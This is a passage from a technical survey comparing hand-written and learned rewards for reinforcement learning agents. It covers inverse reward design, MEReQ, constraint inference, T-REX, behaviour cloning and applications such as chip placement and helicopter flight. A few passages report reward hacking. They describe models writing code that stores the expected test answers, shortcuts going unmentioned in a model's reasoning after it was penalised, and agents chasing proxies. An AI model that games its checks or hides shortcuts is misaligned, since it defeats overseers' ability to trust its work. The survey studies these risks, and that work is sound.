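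The comparison with GAIL isn't quite fair, because GRACE's code could read each object's type and colour directly from the grid, while GAIL's classifier had to work from pictures. Sapora and colleagues invented the task in the third row to make sure it was new to the language model, so that result is more informative. The reward separated expert states from the others perfectly, as it did on every BabyAI task, yet agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward. A reward function can identify success without helping an agent much to reach it. When this happens, the researchers ask the language model to reshape the reward so that it rises steadily along the expert's path. This made learning much faster on the two-door task.

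On simulated robots, GRACE's results were closer to those of neural rewards. With GPT-4o it scored 5,707 on the ant, compared with 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for AIRL, each with 200 recordings. On the humanoid it scored 5,809, while both others scored over 6,500. The researchers suspect that the language model struggles with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. They also applied GRACE to tasks in an Android phone's clock app, using 8 to 12 human recordings per task.

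A person can read the resulting code before training an agent on it, which makes mistakes easier to find. The reward still isn't identifiable, because many programs separate the same two groups of states, and the language model's biases help determine which one the search finds.

### Learning only the correction

In the methods so far, demonstrations have to determine the whole balance between the terms. If a robot already does its job well and a person wants it to behave slightly differently, most of that effort is unnecessary. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, write the person's reward as

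$$R_{\text{person}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\theta\cdot f(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward behind the existing policy and $f$ lists the features on which the person may disagree with it. The method, MEReQ, learns only θ. The person watches the robot and takes over when it does something they don't like. MEReQ then raises the weights of features that are more common while the person is in control than under the current policy, which is the usual maximum entropy gradient restricted to the correction.

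It doesn't even need the formula for $R$. If the old policy π is optimal under maximum causal entropy, its action probabilities already contain what the method needs to know about $R$. The new policy is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_f(s,a)},\qquad Q_f(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\ln\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q_f(s',a')}\Big]$$

with the noise parameter set to 1. Suppose the old policy chooses the middle lane with probability 80% and the right lane with probability 20%, and the correction makes the right lane worth 2 more in the long run. The relative weights become 0.8 and 0.2 × e², or 1.48, so the new policy chooses the right lane 65% of the time.

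In one test, the known reward for a simulated car penalised collisions and rewarded speed, and the person also wanted the car to keep to the right-hand lane. In the other, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a target, and the person wanted it to push near the base so the bottle wouldn't fall over. The table shows how many time steps of human control each method needed before the person intervened less than 5% of the time. The other two methods learn the full reward, starting from either the old policy or a random one.

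| Task | MEReQ | Full reward, old policy | Full reward, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Real robot arm | 423 | 564 | 879 |

MEReQ needed about half as much human control as the better alternative on the car and three quarters as much on the arm. Each figure is an average of only three trials. Larger tests with a simulated person found similar reductions in human control, of 48% and 21%, although the uncertainty ranges for the arm's bottle task overlapped.

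The method needs fewer interventions partly because the designer already knows where the person disagrees with the hand-written reward. If the person also wanted the car to drive more slowly, and speed wasn't among the correction's features, no value of θ could express this. The person would keep taking over, and the method might give the right-hand lane too much weight if traffic there happened to be slower. A designer who isn't sure that the hand-written reward is right can include more features in the correction, which requires more interventions, or treat that reward only as evidence about the intended reward, as inverse reward design does.

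### Learning only what is forbidden

A designer may be confident about the goal but unsure about the constraints. For example, they may know which room a delivery robot must reach but not which corridors are closed. Constraint inference keeps the hand-written goal and looks for states that the expert avoids even though going through them would help reach the goal.

Maximum entropy gives a way to measure how strongly an expert's choices suggest that a route is forbidden. Suppose three routes are equally good under the known goal, and an expert uses only the first two on ten trips. Each trip's route has a probability of one third if all three are allowed and one half if the third is forbidden, so assuming the third is forbidden makes the ten trips together about 58 times as probable. If the third route were instead worse by 5 units of reward, the same assumption would make the trips only 3%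 more probable, because the expert would hardly ever use that route even if it were allowed.

The inference therefore depends on how accurately the designer specified the goal. Suppose the third route has a toll that the expert counts as a loss of 5 units, and the designer left tolls out of the reward. The route will then score the same as the others, so the expert's avoidance of it will look like strong evidence that it is forbidden. A robot that learned this prohibition would avoid the route even in an emergency, when the expert would pay the toll.

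*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that drops two assumptions it attributes to earlier methods, that the reward is completely known and that all the demonstrations come from one kind of expert. The designer lists the features, and the experts fall into groups that weight these features differently but share the same constraints. The demonstrations aren't labelled by group, so the program estimates the probability that each one came from each group. It then updates each group's weights and forbids the unvisited state whose exclusion most increases the probability of all the demonstrations together. It repeats these steps, and stops adding constraints when the improvement becomes small.

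The test used a six-by-six grid with water blocking some squares, and ten recordings each from an expert who liked walking on grass and one who liked rocks. Using two kinds of expert helps because a square that only the grass-lover avoids may just have no grass. The method correctly forbade the water squares, but it also forbade several ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. A robot that obeyed these false constraints could still reach the goal on this map by following either expert's path. If something blocked those paths, it might not take a safe detour.

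## Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

A designer usually tests a reward in a few environments and revises it until the agent behaves well in all of them. The finished reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, but weak evidence about anything they didn't contain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds on this observation with a method that infers the true reward from a written reward and the environment in which the designer tested it, rather than from demonstrations.

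### A model of the designer

Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights and $w^*$ the true weights. Let $\phi(v)$ be the feature expectations of an agent that plans with weights $v$ in the training environment. A perfect designer would write the weights whose resulting behaviour has the highest true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume only that better weights are more likely:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)=\frac{e^{\beta\,w^*\cdot\phi(\tilde w)}}{\tilde Z(w^*)},\qquad \tilde Z(w^*)=\int e^{\beta\,w^*\cdot\phi(v)}\,dv$$

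The number β sets how reliably the designer picks good weights. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, except that the person chooses among rewards instead of actions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true weights are $w$:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\phi(\tilde w)}}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

The written weights affect the posterior only through $\phi(\tilde w)$, the behaviour they produce in training. Two written rewards that lead to the same training behaviour therefore give the same posterior, even if they would lead to opposite behaviour elsewhere.

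$\tilde Z(w)$ is difficult to compute. It differs between candidates $w$, so it doesn't cancel, and it covers every reward the designer could have written. With ten possible values for each of ten weights, there are 10 billion such rewards, and finding $\phi(v)$ for each one requires solving a planning problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first estimates the integral by planning for a random sample of weights. The second replaces the integral over rewards with the sum over paths from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, raised to the power β. The posterior is then the same as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give after β demonstrations with average feature totals $\phi(\tilde w)$, so the written reward in effect counts as β demonstrations.

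### A map with lava

Suppose a robot can reach its target by crossing four squares of grass or going around on six squares of dirt. Each dirt square costs 1. The designer writes a cost of 3 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt path. The true cost of a grass square is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability. Suppose that β = 1 and that half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to each route.

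If the true penalty for grass is 1, the dirt path has a total reward of −6 and the grass path −4, and the designer would write a reward that leads to the dirt path only 12% of the time. If the penalty is 3, the designer would do so 99.8% of the time. The posterior probability that the penalty is 3 is therefore 89%.

The training map has no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever the designer writes. The weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to −10, 0 and 10. On a new map, the robot can cross three squares of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over eight squares of dirt:

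| Weight on lava | Probability | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 33% | −13 | −8 |
| 0 | 33% | −3 | −8 |
| 10 | 33% | 7 | −8 |
| Average | | −3 | −8 |

The designer forgot about lava, so its weight in the written reward is 0, and a robot that maximises that reward drives through it. A robot that maximises the average reward over the posterior does the same, because the average weight on lava is also 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a cautious planner, which picks the route with the highest worst-case reward. That reward is −13 through the lava and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

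### Tests against a literal agent

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The experiments measured how often the robot entered lava.

In the first test, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In the second, it had two sensors that agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, which gave the robot an opportunity for reward hacking. In both tests, a robot using inverse reward design with cautious planning entered lava less often than the literal agent.

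Two harder tests had no lava feature. The robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square, and the written reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When a linear model predicted these values directly from the measurements, the results were similar to those of the simple tests. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The literal agent did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target, and inverse reward design did because it had to fit a linear reward to behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements.

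Cautious planning worked much better when it chose the worst weights separately for each square than when it chose one worst set for the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they had only a sample of possible rewards, and a single sampled reward rarely penalises every dangerous terrain.

The planner also needs a reference point. Redefining the features so that one route totals zero on each makes that route earn zero under every reward, so a worst-case planner will choose it unless another route is better under every sampled reward. Measuring features relative to their average totals in training worked best, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

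No human designer took part in these experiments. In the simple tests, the researchers drew the written weights at random, and in the harder ones they set the values themselves. The results support the inference and the planning but don't show that the model describes how people write rewards.

### A separate reward for each environment

A designer who wants one reward to work in several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. Averaging the weights could give a poor result, because a designer might penalise dirt by 1 on one map and by 10 on another. They instead treated each reward as evidence about the same true weights:

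$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,M_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the environment for which the designer wrote $\tilde w_i$. The robot then plans with the average weights under this posterior.

Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps. Another 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone designed both separate rewards and a single joint reward. The screen showed the path the robot should take, which the researchers had computed from a hidden true reward. This let them measure regret in new environments, meaning the true reward lost compared with the best behaviour.

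Averaged over the two tasks, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than writing a joint reward. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The inference alone might have explained the lower regret, so Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the joint rewards. The separate rewards still did significantly better.

In further studies on grids, the method's advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every map has all five, the designer still has to balance them all at once, and when each has only two, the balance is easy under either method. Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which many different rewards produce the right path were quick to finish, but gave less information about the true reward.

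The main weakness of these studies is that participants only had to reproduce a path they could see, whereas a real designer first has to decide what the robot should do.

### Choosing the next test environment

Both methods learn only from the environments that the designer happens to consider. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, wrote a program that proposes the next one. Each round has four steps:

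1. The designer writes a reward that works in the newest environment, or in all of them so far.
2. The program updates a sample of 500 possible true rewards.
3. It draws 64 random environments and estimates how much a reward written for each would narrow down the sample.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward.

An environment is informative if the possible true rewards lead to different behaviour there, so the current reward often fails in it. In the lava example, a map with lava would be informative. The program has to solve a planning problem for each pair of reward and environment, up to 32,000 in all, which took about four minutes per round.

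The test task was a simulated car merging into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones. He and Dragan compared the environments the program chose with random ones and with those where the cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers, the program's choices led to the lowest regret.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no known true reward this time, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. The program's choices again led to the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed these environments.

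The program can only propose what its simulator can produce, so if no simulated map contains lava, the designer won't see the robot drive into it.

### How reliable the designer is

All these methods depend on β. In the grass example, the probability that the penalty for grass is 3 is 59% with β = 0.1, 89% with β = 1 and 99.8% with β = 3. If the penalty should really be 1 and the designer made a mistake, β = 3 almost rules out the correct value.

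Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. They recommend first measuring β by asking the person to give feedback for a few known rewards, and choosing a low value if that isn't possible. They tested demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands, but not written rewards. Their advice probably applies to written rewards too, because Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all four kinds of feedback fit the Boltzmann-rational model.

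A designer may also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes exactly. For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate's worst cases show how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model of the person is inaccurate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a more hopeful result, identifying mild conditions under which the error in the inferred weights is at most proportional to the error in that model.

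Designers working by trial and error also tend to fit a reward to one learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found. The inference then has to use the behaviour that this algorithm produced in training, because an ideal planner might behave differently under the same reward.

Sometimes two sources of evidence conflict so strongly that at least one model of the person must be wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives a meaningless answer, because at least one of them is very low for any possible reward.

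Their method simulates agents trained on each of the two rewards, mixes their behaviour in random proportions and infers a reward from each mixture. They prove that an agent that follows any of these rewards does at least as well as the worse of the two original agents, if it plans with the same noise as the model. In a toy kitchen, a robot with this uncertainty and a penalty for closing off options usually made dough, which both dishes need, and then waited, as it should. But if Alice wanted pasta, the robot would already have used up the flour. A variant that mixes the two rewards feature by feature saves the flour in such cases, but gives the robot less guidance about what to make.

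### Lava or gold

A robot that plans cautiously treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous. In the lava example, the unknown terrain could just as well have been worth 10, and the robot would still have taken the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and expected asking the designer further questions to be key to solving this.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). In their example, Alice writes a reward for a program that books flights. She penalises price and stopovers but forgets overnight flights, because the best flight in training was a daytime one. Her reward doesn't show whether she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. The program therefore offers her two rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight.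 Neither flight is the best available, but her choice reveals the missing preference. In tests with simulated designers, having them choose from small sets of options led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions.

Another approach is to rely on a mentor for caution. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) maximises expected value at almost all times, and the mentor intervenes less and less often.

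Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep worst-case planning but limit how wrong the written reward can be. They assume that it has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward wherever a trusted reference policy goes. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, a new policy improves on it by at least

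$$r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-G^2}$$

where $G$ is the new policy's average written reward and $D$ measures how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. For example, let $r=0.6$ and $G=1$. If $D=1.25$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2. If $D=2$, the bound is −0.2, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. An agent that maximises this bound can pursue the written reward, but only while its behaviour stays fairly familiar. It still won't go for gold in a place the reference policy never visits, because the worst possible reward there has no lower limit.

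On five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic policy, this approach had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises unfamiliar behaviour but treats a single written reward as correct. The designer still has to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They also tried a less cautious version, limited to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing in training.

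### Features that nobody listed

Inverse reward design has the same trouble with missing features, because Bayesian inference can't find a reward that isn't among the candidates. If the robot's only features are the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of the three gives every terrain the correct reward.

Considering more flexible candidates for the true reward can help. Mindermann and colleagues asked simulated designers to choose among linear rewards, and used the answers to infer a true reward that also depended on products of features. When the researchers wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, the program assigned high probability to a reward that performed badly. They note that their questions can't determine the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava.

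In He and Dragan's method, the designer can add a feature after seeing a proposed environment in which the car misbehaves. The program then recomputes the posterior from all the rewards written so far, with the new feature included. The designer doesn't have to rewrite the earlier rewards, but does have to recognise what is missing and find a way to measure it.

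## Choosing between a hand-written and a learned reward

Writing a reward by hand makes the most sense when a simple program can check whether the agent has succeeded. Learning a reward from demonstrations is more useful when people can do the task well but can't say exactly what makes a result good.

### When a program can check success

The rules of chess determine who has won, so a designer can reward winning without choosing weights or using an expert's demonstrations. Rawat and Rust describe how programs trained on this reward through self-play surpassed the best human players and the best earlier chess programs. Inferring the same goal from grandmasters' games would have been less direct.

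Developers use hand-written rewards to train language models on mathematics and code. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Nobody has to describe good reasoning or a well-designed program, and the model can find methods that no demonstrator used.

The weakness of this approach is that a check usually covers only part of the task. A faulty argument can end in the right number, and a faulty program can pass its tests. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests about 60% of the time, but 100 random tests less than 1% of the time. More tests don't help if the model can read them, because it can write a program that stores the expected answers. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding the tests and changing them often. A proof checker is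 stricter because it verifies every step of an argument, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

Penalising shortcuts is another option, but the penalty needs as much care as the original reward. In the training run that Dragan and Popa describe, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose.

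### Easier to show than to state

In a helicopter manoeuvre called the tic-toc, the tail points at the ground while the helicopter pitches rapidly backwards and forwards. A reward for this needs a target path that the helicopter can fly, and the pitch, thrust and movement all affect one another. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, tried extensively to specify such a path by hand and failed repeatedly. When they learned the path from a pilot's demonstrations instead, the helicopter flew the manoeuvre on its first attempt.

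The demonstrations supplied only the target path, and the reward was a hand-chosen penalty for straying from it. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers typically kept the best five flights. They couldn't average these, because the pilot flew at varying speeds and the average of several flights may be physically impossible. Their algorithm treats each flight as a noisy version of one intended path, stretched or compressed in time. It alternates between lining up the recordings and estimating a path that fits both the recordings and the helicopter's dynamics.

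Given a path that the helicopter could fly, a wide range of penalties worked well. Describing the goal had been difficult, but the exact weights mattered much less. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues had already used a pilot's flights to help find a reward for four other manoeuvres.

During rolls on the spot, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres with a new controller that followed a learned path, compared with 4.6 metres with an earlier controller that followed a hand-specified path. The new controller also used a better model of the helicopter's dynamics, so the learned path may account for only part of the improvement. The pilot agreed that the new controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

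The same researchers mixed the two approaches when they taught the helicopter to land without engine power. For the glide, they wrote down target speeds for the rotor and the helicopter, based on typical values from the pilot's flights. For the last half metre, they set the target as a level helicopter with zero velocity. The flare in between, which slows the helicopter before it lands, was much harder to specify, so they used the pilot's best demonstration, slowed down to bring the forward speed to zero. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage.

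### Trade-offs between known measurements

Sometimes the designer can measure everything that matters but doesn't know how much weight to give each measurement. The learned route costs for Pittsburgh taxis and Google Maps address this problem, and so does a recent study of chip design. Engineers decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memories, and the layout affects wire length, wire crowding and whether signals arrive on time.

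*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares learned rewards with MaskPlace, an earlier system whose hand-written reward favors short wires. MaskPlace estimates wire length from the smallest rectangle around each group of connected blocks and updates the reward each time the agent places a block.

For the learned rewards, Chen and colleagues obtained 50 layouts, made with the help of a human expert, for one chip design in each of two collections. A finished layout doesn't show the order in which the expert placed the blocks, so they assumed an order and turned each layout into a step-by-step demonstration. One version of their method applied IQ-Learn to the demonstrations, and the other used them to train a network to prefer the expert's position for a block to a random legal position. Both versions used the same policy network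 and training method as MaskPlace, so the comparison mainly tests the reward.

On one of the designs that supplied the demonstrations, the agent with the hand-written reward used 7.21 metres of wire, less than the expert's 7.71, but its total timing shortfall was 36% larger. The agent had done well on the reward it was given, while the expert had accepted longer wires in return for better timing. The agent trained with IQ-Learn used 8.91 metres of wire, and its timing shortfall was 11% larger than the expert's.

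Chen and colleagues then applied a reward learned from one design to seven others in the same collection, without retraining it. The table shows the average reduction on each measure, compared with the hand-written reward:

| Measure | Reward from demonstrations | Reward from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 9% | 4% |
| Congestion | 80% | 24% |
| Number of signal paths that are too slow | 37% | 14% |

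These averages come from the results for the individual designs. The paper's text gives 21% instead of 37% for slow paths and describes the two congestion figures as horizontal and vertical, although they are the results for the two learned rewards.

The reward learned from demonstrations improved the slowest signal path on only four of the seven designs. The hand-written reward measured only wire length, so a designer who added terms for congestion and timing might have closed much of the gap. The study is good evidence against using wire length alone, but weaker evidence against hand-written rewards in general.

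### When cloning is enough

If the agent will work in the same environment as the expert and only has to match the expert, it may not need a reward at all. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that the expected loss of reward is at most on the order of

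$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent, and $n$ is the number of recordings. With a million policies, 100 recordings and a total reward of at most 1, the bound is on the order of 0.14 for a task of any length. The standard guarantee for cloning has an extra factor equal to the number of steps, so for a task of 100 steps it is 100 times weaker.

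This result assumes that one of the learner's policies is exactly the expert's, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert acts partly at random and can earn reward at every step, the worst-case loss of reward again grows with the square of the task's length. In tests on a walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the available reward that the clones lost didn't grow with the task's length. Cloning can still fail badly when the learner can't represent the expert's policy, as with the simulated humanoid whose controller saw only part of the state.

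A clone can also help compare other policies. Suppose a taxi company wants to know which of two automated drivers its best human driver would prefer on the same streets. If the human driver follows the maximum causal entropy model, the company can use the clone's log action probabilities as rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that these rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does.

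### Doing better than the expert

If a program can measure success, as in chess, the simplest way to surpass the expert is to train on that measurement. If it can't, people may still be able to judge which of two attempts was better.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the total learned reward of a recording τ. The model gives the probability that recording $j$ is better than recording $i$ as

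$$P(j\text{ better than }i)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}$$

T-REX adjusts the reward network to make the given ranking of demonstrations as probable as possible, then trains an agent on the learned reward. A reward of zero everywhere no longer explains the data, because it gives every comparison a probability of 50%.

For example, suppose a robot walks one, two and three metres in three recordings, and a person ranks the longer walks higher. A reward of 1 per metre gives each longer walk at least a 73% probability of being better than a shorter one. It also scores a ten-metre walk higher than any of the recordings, so a robot trained on it will try to walk further. Matching the average recording would only teach the robot to walk two metres.

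A reward learned from ranked recordings may favor something that merely accompanies progress. If the robot also swings its arms more in the better recordings, a reward for swinging its arms fits the ranking as well as a reward for progress does. A new agent trained on that reward could then stand still and swing its arms.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 recordings per game from partly trained agents. They ranked the recordings by the true score but hid the score from the reward network. The table shows five of the games, with the best average over three training runs for T-REX and GAIL:

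| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.28 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The demonstrators were weak, so the results don't show that T-REX can surpass a skilled expert. In Pong, the ranking associated longer games with better play, so the agent learned to prefer long games, but it still lost on average. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the scores of better games poorly, but the agent happened to find a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge.

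When trained on recordings of human beginners, T-REX outperformed the best recording in three of five games. Brown and colleagues also hired people online to rank the recordings of the partly trained agents. The comparisons from these rankings agreed with the true scores 63% to 88% of the time, and agents trained on them beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Later methods try to do without the person's ranking. D-REX, also by Brown and colleagues, clones the demonstrator, adds increasing noise to the clone, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that D-REX, like any method meant to surpass the expert, needs an environment where the agent can practise. Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, add bonuses for trying uncertain actions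 and for reaching states that differ from the demonstrations. Their method surpasses the expert on Atari games and simulated robots, but this exploration could be dangerous on a real machine.

A designer may also not know which demonstrators are skilled. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each person's skill from differences between the recordings. Suppose 90% of Anna's recorded actions come from the best policy, compared with 10% of Ben's. If they supply equal numbers of recordings, an action that only the best policy takes will appear nine times as often in Anna's. The method starts with a guess at everyone's skill, uses it to estimate which actions are good, updates the skill estimates to match, and repeats.

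The recordings would look the same if Anna were the poor demonstrator and the labels "good" and "bad" were swapped, so an expert has to judge at least one action. In simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as training on only the optimal demonstrations, even when just 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data was optimal. But it assumes that all demonstrators share the same good policy and the same bad one, which is unlikely to be exactly true of people. Kim and colleagues point out a related limitation of rankings, which don't help with demonstrators who are equally good but specialise in different tasks.

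### New environments and readable rewards

A hand-written reward that specifies outcomes can stay the same when the environment changes, but it may leave out something that appears only in the new environment. A learned reward may depend on details of the old environment, and demonstrations from a single environment can't guarantee that it will transfer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel behaviour, says that a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference and not, for example, the congestion in one city. It recommends testing the reward in several environments and stating which differences in reward the data can identify.

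Some designers also need a reward that other people can read, perhaps because a regulator or customer has to approve it. A weighted sum of a few named features is readable whether a person or an algorithm sets the weights. A neural reward is much harder to interpret, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that its raw values aren't economic utilities, so they can't be used directly to calculate how many minutes of delay a scenic route is worth. The learned helicopter path is easier to interpret because a pilot can plot it and see whether the loops are round.

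People can test a reward even when they can't read it. Chen and colleagues checked how often their rewards scored the expert's position for a block above randomly chosen alternatives. The reward learned from preferences ranked the expert's position higher 100% of the time on the design used for training, but only 9% of the time on a very different design, which is no better than chance. Yet on that second design, the agent trained on this reward still outperformed the one trained on the hand-written reward on all six measures. A test of individual choices can therefore poorly predict how well an agent will do the whole task.

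### What each approach costs

| Approach | People's work | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | Choosing terms and weights, then revising them | A full training run for each revision |
| Learned reward | Recording demonstrations and choosing features or a network | Usually repeated updates to both the reward and the policy |
| Ranked demonstrations | Recording attempts and comparing them | A classifier, then a full training run |
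| Behaviour cloning | Recording demonstrations | Supervised learning, with no simulator |

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls behavioral cloning computationally efficient and notes that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the agent can interact with the environment after learning the reward. The amount of interaction can be large. In the Atari tests, T-REX needed only 12 recordings per game, but it then trained each agent on 50 million frames.

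Either approach can take less of the designer's time. A win in chess takes almost no time to specify, but every attempt to write down the tic-toc, a helicopter manoeuvre, failed. Using demonstrations, Abbeel, Coates and Ng could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour, after a one-time recording of 20 minutes of general flight data. Rankings also take time. For each game, Brown and colleagues collected six judgements on each of the 66 possible pairs of 12 recordings, or 396 in total. The time spent learning a reward can be worthwhile if the reward is reused many times. Chen and colleagues learned rewards from two chip designs and reused them on 12 others.

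Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the amounts of data that the two problems require. They consider an observer who can explore the environment, ask what the expert would do, and has to recover the whole set of rewards that explain the expert. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, their algorithm needs on the order of

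$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to reach an accuracy of ε. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number that grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$. With 50 states, inferring the rewards could therefore take about 50 times as many episodes, ignoring differences in how the two depend on $H$. An agent with a known reward only has to predict the consequences of its actions well enough for that reward, while the observer has to predict them well enough for every reward that might explain the expert.

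Zhao and colleagues also prove that this goal requires some extra data. Their lower bound on the number of samples has an extra factor equal to the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) cites an earlier lower bound that grows with the square of the number of states, for an observer who can sample any state directly.

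Most designers don't need to recover the whole set of rewards that explain the expert's behavior. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) show in *Reward Compatibility* that this can't be done efficiently in very large environments without further assumptions, even when the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They propose testing individual rewards instead. A reward is compatible with the expert if the expert's return under it is close to the best possible return. In the linear setting, the amount of data this test needs depends on the number of features but not on the number of states.

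On the country road, always overtaking is the best policy if the penalty for each attempt is 2, so an expert who does this has a gap of zero. If the penalty were 5, the expert's return would be about −2.5, while staying behind the lorry would give 0. A designer can check a hand-written reward against a few demonstrations in the same way. A large gap means either the reward is wrong or the expert isn't very good.

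### Matching the approach to the task

| Condition | Preferred approach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check success | Hand-written reward | The agent passes the check without doing the task |
| The goal is hard to describe but easy to demonstrate | Target or reward learned from demonstrations | The demonstrations leave out important situations |
| The goal is clear but the trade-offs are not | Hybrid model with learned weights | The designer leaves out a feature |
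| The environment stays the same and the expert's level is enough | Behaviour cloning | The learner can't represent the expert's policy |
| The environment will change | Hand-written outcomes, or a reward learned in several environments | The reward omits something new or depends on the old environment |
| The agent should surpass the expert | Measured success if possible, otherwise ranked demonstrations | The reward favours something that only accompanies progress |
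| People must be able to read the reward | A few named features with written or learned weights | The weights reflect missing features |

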